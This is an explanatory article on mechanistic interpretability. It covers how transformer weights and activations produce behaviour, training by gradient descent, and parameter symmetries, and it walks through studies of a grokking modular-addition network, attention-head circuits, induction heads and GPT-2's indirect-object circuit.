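# How neural network weights produce trained behaviour, and how well this is understood

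## What weights are and what it would mean to understand them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few other simple operations. The output also depends on the network's weights (or parameters), which are numbers that each set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Engineers choose which parts connect to which, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them until the network's outputs come close to the desired outputs for a large set of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions or even trillions of weights, and anyone with a copy of the file that stores them can read every one.

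The weights are easy to read, but explaining why they produce a certain behaviour takes research. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does from its internal parts. They also study activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next.

### From a token to a probability

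Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Given the input "The cat sat on the", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One such model, Gaperon, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each position in the text (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

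In a model of that size, the example's last token, "the", starts as a row of 4,096 numbers in a weight matrix called the embedding. That row is the first value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the stream to a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

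Each of the 32 layers makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from its attention heads, units that copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head multiplies the vector at "the" by one weight matrix to get a query, and the vectors at all positions so far by another to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. These fractions set how much the head takes from each position, and two further matrices set what it takes and the form in which it adds the result. Researchers call the fractions "attention weights", a misleading name because they are activations, which the model computes afresh for every text.

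The second addition comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

MLP(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out

where x is the vector in the residual stream, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and g is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number by itself. The numbers that come out of g are the activations of the layer's neurons. A neuron's incoming weights, one column of W_in, determine which patterns in the stream make it active. Its outgoing weights, one row of W_out, are the vector that it adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues, and at Gaperon's width that rule of thumb would give about 16,000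 neurons per layer.

After the last layer, one more weight matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at "the" into a score for each vocabulary entry, called a logit. Softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

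Because the layers only add to the stream, the final logits are a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding, as Ferrando and colleagues show. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector, this decomposition is exact, so a researcher can calculate how much a given head in layer 20 added directly to the logit of "mat". This doesn't explain why the head added that much, since its own input was the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

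### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For next-token prediction the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that was the second of the three tokens above, the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. One training step then changes every weight w by the same rule:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

∂L/∂w is the gradient of the loss L with respect to that weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly. The learning rate η is a small number that keeps the step short. A weight of 0.300 with a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.295. The software finds the gradients by working backwards from the output. In the example, the gradient for the correct token's logit is 0.245 − 1, or about −0.76, so raising that logit would lower the loss. The software then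 uses the chain rule of calculus to work back from this figure through all the layers and find the gradient for each weight. In practice the loss is an average over a large batch of text, and most developers use refinements of the update rule that also draw on past gradients.

Developers usually apply such steps in three stages, all of which change the same weights. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This stage gives the model most of its abilities. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as well-answered questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The order varies somewhat between laboratories, and some alternate between the last two stages.

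Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of prediction attempts in the trillions and compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, likewise says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models are "almost grown". The comparison fits because the update rule depends only on the loss, so two sets of weights with the same loss are equally good for the purposes of training, however different they look to a reader.

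### A network with six weights

A network's weights can look very different from the behaviour they produce, even in a network small enough to work through by hand. One such network takes two numbers, x and y, and returns the distance between them. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(x − y), the second computes ReLU(y − x), and the output is their sum. For x = 5 and y = 2, the first unit gives 3, the second gives ReLU(−3) = 0, and the output is 3. If the inputs are swapped, the second unit gives the 3 instead. At most one unit is active at a time, and the output is always the absolute difference |x − y|.

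The network has four incoming weights and two outgoing ones. Here they are in the original, after the two units trade places, and after a change that doubles the first unit's incoming weights and halves its outgoing weight:

| Version | Unit 1: incoming; outgoing | Unit 2: incoming; outgoing | Activations for x = 5, y = 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1); 1 | (−1, 1); 1 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
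| Units swapped | (−1, 1); 1 | (1, −1); 1 | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | (2, −2); ½ | (−1, 1); 1 | 6 and 0 | 3 |

The swap reverses the sign of all four incoming weights and the rescaling doubles an activation, but neither changes the output for any input.

Mathematicians call such changes parameter symmetries. The swap works in any layer of interchangeable units, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the general form of the second change as multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α. This works only if the unit's nonlinear function σ satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z). ReLU meets this condition, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward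 ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that other common choices, such as the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions, do not, so rescaling applies to fewer networks than swapping.

Attention allows even more freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix leaves every attention score the same if the key matrix is changed to compensate. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, provided every matrix that interacts with it is rotated too.

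So a single weight has no meaning on its own. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the principle behind this: any property that changes under a function-preserving transformation belongs to the particular choice of weights, not to the learned function.

Despite these symmetries, each weight has definite effects within a given network. Setting the first unit's outgoing weight to zero in the original network, for example, lowers the output for x = 5 and y = 2 from 3 to 0. But the symmetries do mean that a weight's value can't be interpreted without its neighbours. Some combinations of weights stay the same: the product of the first unit's incoming weight for x and its outgoing weight is 1 × 1 before the rescaling and 2 × ½ after it, and the product of a head's query and key matrices is likewise unchanged. The symmetries also don't show that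 neurons are meaningless. A function that acts on each neuron separately rules out free rotation among them, so Ferrando and colleagues consider neurons more likely than arbitrary dimensions to carry a meaning of their own, though whether they do is an empirical question.

### Four things called understanding

Neuroscientists faced this problem before language models made it pressing. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history, and raises the question of what it would still mean to understand them. Part of the difficulty is that "understand" can mean at least four things: having a complete description of the network, predicting its behaviour, explaining that behaviour by a mechanism, and changing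 it on purpose. The reader now has all four for the six-weight network, but for a large language model it is possible to have some without the others.

The weights and the rules of arithmetic together give a complete description of a neural network's computation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) say that researchers have this "complete description" but that no one understands how the processing works. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box" to the usual "black box" because everything inside is visible, but he says in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* that "we just don’t know what it means yet".

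A model's weights are less useful for predicting its behaviour than they may seem. Anyone with the weights can run the model on an input and get the exact probabilities it assigns, but this only shows what the model does on that input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of just ten tokens, and a model's safety often depends on inputs that nobody has tried. Useful prediction means working out what the model will do on such inputs without running it, and Quanta Magazine reports that the recorded weights and activations are little help with this. Nor does prediction necessarily require knowing the mechanism. A person who has used a chatbot for a month can often guess how it will respond to a complaint without knowing what a weight is.

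An explanation by mechanism names parts of the network and shows how they jointly produce the behaviour. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics covers everything a differential does, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears. A list of weights is like the quantum description. Activations are plentiful too, and the computer scientist David Bau calls them "an embarrassment of data" in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Finding information in them, however, is only half of an explanation. Researchers have trained simple classifiers that recover a user's likely gender from a model's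 activations, but Bau stresses that the model might not use that information in its answer.

Deliberate change is the most confusing of the four because it is often possible without the others. Fine-tuning changes behaviour reliably enough for commercial products, but Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a newsletter essay from October 2026, describes current practice as poking at models without any real idea of why it did or did not work. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a concept was stored in one part of a model but could alter it by editing another. In other cases, they switched a part off and the remaining parts took over its function. A successful edit alone is therefore weak evidence that the editor has found the mechanism.

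Researchers can sometimes both explain a model's behaviour and change it. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce examined why Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. For positions throughout the network, the lab had already collected the kinds of text that made each one most active, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. Some of the positions most active on this question had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 when the numbers are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. If Anyone Builds It praises the work but adds that the same repair in a five-line program would have been trivial. The result also covers only one question, and knowing what a position tends to respond to is far from knowing everything it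 does.

Researchers mostly agree that the last three kinds of understanding remain partial at best. From 2023 on, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US and British governments that recent advances had resolved the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don’t understand how neural networks work". *If Anyone Builds It*, which collects both statements, guesses that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Its writers have long argued that AI development is dangerous, but few in the field would say the work is nearly done. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic",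 with many intriguing results but little consensus on a framework for them. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard was more optimistic, telling Quanta Magazine, "We’re well ahead of where we were five years ago."

A public argument about how far off this understanding is began on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay claiming that most neurons in modern language models have one main job that people can identify. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and its audit of a language model preliminary. The article also quotes Nanda, who found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

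## A small network whose weights have been read in full

Researchers understand a few small transformers far better than any language model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the best-known of these to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Its input is two numbers followed by an equals sign, each a single token. At the equals sign, it produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers.

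The network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, a 128-dimensional residual stream, and roughly 227,000 weights in total. Training covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, yet the trained network also got nearly all the others right. A memorised table of answers couldn't do that, so the weights had to contain some general method of adding.

### Addition as rotation

The method resembles adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1 because the hand passes 12 and starts again. Addition modulo 5 works the same way on a circle with five positions, 72° apart. The angles of 3 and 4 are 216° and 288°, which add up to 504°. That is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. This is correct because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

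A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine. The embedding weights turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. In the modulo 5 example with k = 1, w is 72°, so 3 becomes the pair (−0.809, −0.588) and 4 becomes (0.309, −0.951).

The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine the two pairs by the angle-addition identities:

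cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 3 and 4, the first line gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81 and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°.

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the weights can hold them as fixed numbers. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum:

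| Candidate c | Angle of c | 144° minus that angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 72° | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 144° | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 216° | −72° | 0.309 |
| 4 | 288° | −144° | −0.809 |

With 113 positions on the circle, wrong answers can score much closer to the correct one. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. The network separates them by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35 the same wrong candidate scores −0.990, so its total over these two frequencies is about 0, while the correct answer's is 2.

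The multiplication in the middle is hard because a weighted sum can't multiply a number that comes from a by one that comes from b. An attention head can, since it multiplies whatever it copies by an attention fraction, and both depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns that cancel out, and they only strengthen the embeddings. The MLP layer forms the products for the remaining three frequencies.

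### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

The main tool was the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present in the embedding weights, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The researchers also multiplied the MLP's outgoing weights by the unembedding to get one matrix from neurons to logits. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size.

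They then measured the neurons' output along those ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) and −43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb). The identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, so these are very close. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

Waves in the weights could still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers used ablation, removing parts of the computation to test whether the network relied on them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. That reduction was tiny in absolute terms, because the loss was only 0.00000024 to begin with and the answers were already right. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations gave stronger evidence. The loss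 rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Formulas with a single frequency fit 433 of the 512 neurons well. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values, while leaving the other 79 neurons unchanged, raised the loss by just 3%.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same method but used other frequencies (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one case). Their weights therefore differ by more than the swaps and rescalings that leave a network's function unchanged.

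### Grokking

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported such sudden generalisation long after memorisation and called it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, so they could look for it in earlier versions of the network using two altered forms of the loss. "Restricted loss" keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits, so it falls as the circular method improves. "Excluded loss" removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs, so it rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers.

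Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies, and training loss and excluded loss fell together. From then until epoch 9,400, ordinary training and test loss hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The researchers call this phase circuit formation. In the last phase, cleanup, which ran to about epoch 14,000, the memorised solution disappeared and test loss suddenly dropped. So the network had already learned the general method before test loss dropped, but what remained of the memorised solution was causing errors on unseen pairs.

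The likely cause is weight decay, an addition to the update rule that shrinks all weights a little at every step. The circular method solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, and the networks never grokked without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity. The amount of training data also matters. With 60% or more of the pairs in training, the network generalised straight away, and with 20% or less it hadn't done so after 40,000 epochs. This would make sense if memorising each extra pair requires larger weights but the circular method doesn't.

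*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a theory of such competition between the two solutions correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network goes back to memorising when training continues on less data. In "semi-grokking", a network improves late in training but does not reach full accuracy.

It's less clear how far the three phases apply elsewhere. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and traced it to the overall size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no layers where a circuit could form. Language models also change abruptly during training, for instance when they develop induction heads, which continue repeated text. But the measures for the addition network depend on frequencies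 that the researchers knew only after training, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when an abrupt change will come.

### The clock and the pizza

A slightly different network may add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention fractions at a constant value, so that the heads could no longer multiply. These networks still learned the task, using a method the researchers named the Pizza. They named Nanda's method the Clock.

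The Pizza method starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. Modulo 5, the sums 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 4 all equal 2. Their midpoints lie in the directions 72°, 72° and 252°, which is a single line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. Doubling the angle gives 144° in all three cases, once full turns are taken off. The midpoints differ in their distance from the centre, however, and that distance scales the score:

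|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The correct answer therefore scores 1 for 1 + 1, 0.809 for 3 + 4 and only 0.309 for 0 + 2. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the network barely separates one line from another. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

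A measure called "distance irrelevance" tests for this weakness. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between a and b. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and a standard transformer 0.85. Some other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. A full explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another, even when both learned from the same sums.

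### A proof for the MLP layer

Neither study explained how the MLP layer computes its outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs but treated the layer itself as a black box. In a Pizza network, the layer doubles the angle of the midpoint.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, an angle that shifts its wave along the circle. The wave in its outgoing weights has almost exactly twice that phase. The phases of different neurons spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons' outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with many narrow rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the area would be exact:

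∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, apart from the factor for the midpoint's distance. The real layer has 512 neurons, and its sums differ from the exact areas by 3% to 5%.

They measured that error by trying all inputs, which works for any small network and takes no insight. A better test of an explanation is whether it allows a shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had introduced this test, using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The researcher turns the explanation into a program that calculates a worst-case guarantee from the weights. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee with less computation. Those transformers had no MLP layer, though, and small unexplained errors still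 accumulated in the proofs.

For the addition network, Yip and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the layer on every input. The bound is between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% gives some information, but these bounds are more than ten times the true error. The researchers say this is because they don't completely understand the numerical integration. The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron.

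### One algorithm or two?

Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted their Pizza network's logits better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. Weaker waves at twice the main frequency were making up for the trouble with opposite numbers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula accounts for 81% of the variance in artificial logits built from the other. The 95% fit in the original study is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism on its own.

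In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a single account of both methods, based on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and several frequencies together single out one answer. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. At this level of description, Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out the same algorithm.

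Several of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice" (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded Zhong's own trained networks and examined the inputs to the neurons at a single frequency. In both the Pizza network and the supposed Clock network, these inputs formed a flat disc. Adding two points on a circle gives this shape, whereas multiplying them would have put the inputs on the circle itself.

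If this holds generally, the MLP layer does most of the multiplying that researchers had credited to attention. The study makes the analysis of individual heads the least secure part of the reading of the modulo 113 network, but doesn't directly refute it, because the study used modulus 59. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained modulo 31, score at least 0.976 on distance irrelevance, far towards the Clock end, but this test uses only the logits, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

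Researchers agree more about where the frequencies come from. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed networks without attention and again found output phases at twice the input phases. Each neuron starts with random weights that contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts strongest and with the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. That would explain why Nanda's five networks learned different frequencies. The experiments used ReLU, but the proofs mostly cover a simpler network whose neurons square their input.

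### Why this network was readable

The choice of task made this network much easier to understand. Researchers knew the correct answer to every possible input and could check all 12,769 in moments. The network was also small enough for them to examine each head and neuron, although Nanda and colleagues still describe significant manual effort. Most helpful of all, the right mathematical tool had long existed. The Fourier transform turned matrices that looked like noise into a handful of waves. For a language model, no comparable formula gives the right reply to a complaint, and nobody knows in advance which transform would make the weights look simple. Even with these advantages, researchers took almost two more years to explain the small network's MLP layer, and they still disagree about what its attention heads contribute.

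## How attention weights move information, and how they form in training

Attention heads are easiest to interpret in transformers that have no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues studied one- and two-layer versions of these networks and found a way to read a head's behaviour from its weights. A head's four weight matrices act only in pairs, so the method uses the product of each pair, which is more informative than either matrix alone.

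### Two products

Let x_d be the residual-stream vector at the current position (the destination) and x_s the vector at an earlier position (the source). The head's score for that pair of positions is

score(d, s) = (W_Q x_d) · (W_K x_s) = x_dᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_s

Softmax turns the scores into attention fractions A_ds. The head then adds this vector to the stream at the current position:

output(d) = Σ_s A_ds · (W_O W_V) x_s

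The query–key product W_Qᵀ W_K, or W_QK for short, determines where the head attends. The value–output product W_O W_V, or W_OV, determines what the head copies from there.

Both products act on residual-stream vectors, and the separate numbers in those vectors have no obvious meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied the products through the embedding W_E and the unembedding W_U:

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E  and  W_U W_OV W_E

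Each result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the query–key table, the entry in row "in" and column "keep" is the score that an earlier "keep" receives when the current token is "in". In the value–output table, the entry in row "mind" and column "keep" is the amount the head adds to the logit of "mind" if it attends entirely to "keep". If both entries are large, the head completes "keep … in" with "mind".

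The tables also explain some mistakes. Suppose the same head also completes "keep … at" with "bay". The value–output table doesn't depend on the current token, so attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors in trained heads.

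With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database without having its contents in one's head. They summarised the value–output tables using eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when a matrix raises the logits of the tokens it receives. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. The test isn't conclusive, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

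In deeper models, a head's input also includes what earlier layers have added to the stream. Tables built from the embedding alone therefore omit part of what the head responds to, including the part that the best-known type of head depends on.

### Induction heads

An induction head completes a repeated pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head raises the logit of B. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the head raises the logit of the first token of "Dursley" at the next "Mrs".

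This takes two heads in different layers. In the text "A B C A", the earlier head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a mark that identifies the token there. The position of B then holds both B itself and a mark for A. At the final A, the later head forms its query from A, but its keys come from the marks, so the query matches the position of B. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0 (numbers chosen for illustration), the attention fractions are:

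| Position | Token | Mark from the earlier head | Score | Attention fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The later head's value–output product then copies B from position 2 and raises its logit.

The match can also be calculated from the weights by multiplying the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV, with the embedding on both sides. The result is a table of how strongly each current token matches each mark. For induction, every token should match its own mark best. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in this table and in their value–output tables. These heads also kept working on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help.

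### Who gets the drink?

Induction heads also appear in the first detailed circuit for a natural-language task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56.

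To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the logits. They replaced a head's output along one route through the model with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured the change in the margin. This led them to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Where it attends in the example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Mark "went" with the name before it |
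| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by the induction mechanism |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | From "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
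| Negative name movers | From "to" to the names | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Varies | Replace the name movers if someone removes them |

Together the heads find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other. The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output mainly as a pointer to the first "John", so the induction heads are not completing a pattern here. The weights support the account of the name movers. When the researchers passed names through a name mover's value–output product and the unembedding, the same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

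Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same template and three different names, because setting the output to zero can disrupt later parts of the model that rely on its usual value. The average keeps information about the grammar but removes information about which name is repeated. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the margin. However, they left all the MLP layers in place, and the model couldn't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

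Ablating the three name movers together lowered the margin by only 5%, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, took over. Some of these had behaved quite differently before the ablation. The small drop alone would make the name movers seem almost irrelevant. The researchers suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

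Because of such backups, a circuit can match the model well and still be incomplete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin. A harder test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the model and check whether the two still agree. They did when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes, but a search for the sets that caused the most disagreement found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original margin.

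The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more mistakes. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

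Their 99.3% figure also measures only which of two names scored higher, and the average probability of "Mary" was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the task, possibly because its scoring was stricter. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

### A short window in training

Induction heads appear suddenly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work from. They measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, this gap was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it grew to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. A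 gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Models of very different sizes ended up with the same gap.

Induction heads formed during the same period of training, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't combine heads across layers, didn't form induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

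This part of the evidence is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might have learned at this stage to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. They had only 15 snapshots across training for the large models, so the timing is weaker evidence for those models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports causal evidence from models with a changed architecture. In these models, each key mixes the current position's key with the previous one's, in a proportion learned during training. A head can then match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, even one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than unmodified models of the same depth. The result shows that making induction easier is enough to make the jump in in-context learning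 happen earlier, though it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in larger models.

The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing heads again showed that induction heads causally contribute to in-context learning, but gave weaker evidence that they account for most of it, because attention and MLP layers can also produce it together. The researchers did not run this test on the largest models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning there rests on correlation and on the similarity to smaller models.

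Later experiments intervened on the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the 100 steps around their emergence. *Patterning* (2026) changed the mix of data from the start. In a small language model, giving more weight to texts with repeated patterns produced earlier and stronger induction heads, and suppressing such texts prevented the induction circuit from forming. The two results are compatible if evidence for induction has to build up over many steps, so that losing most of the samples from a few steps near the end of that build-up makes little difference.

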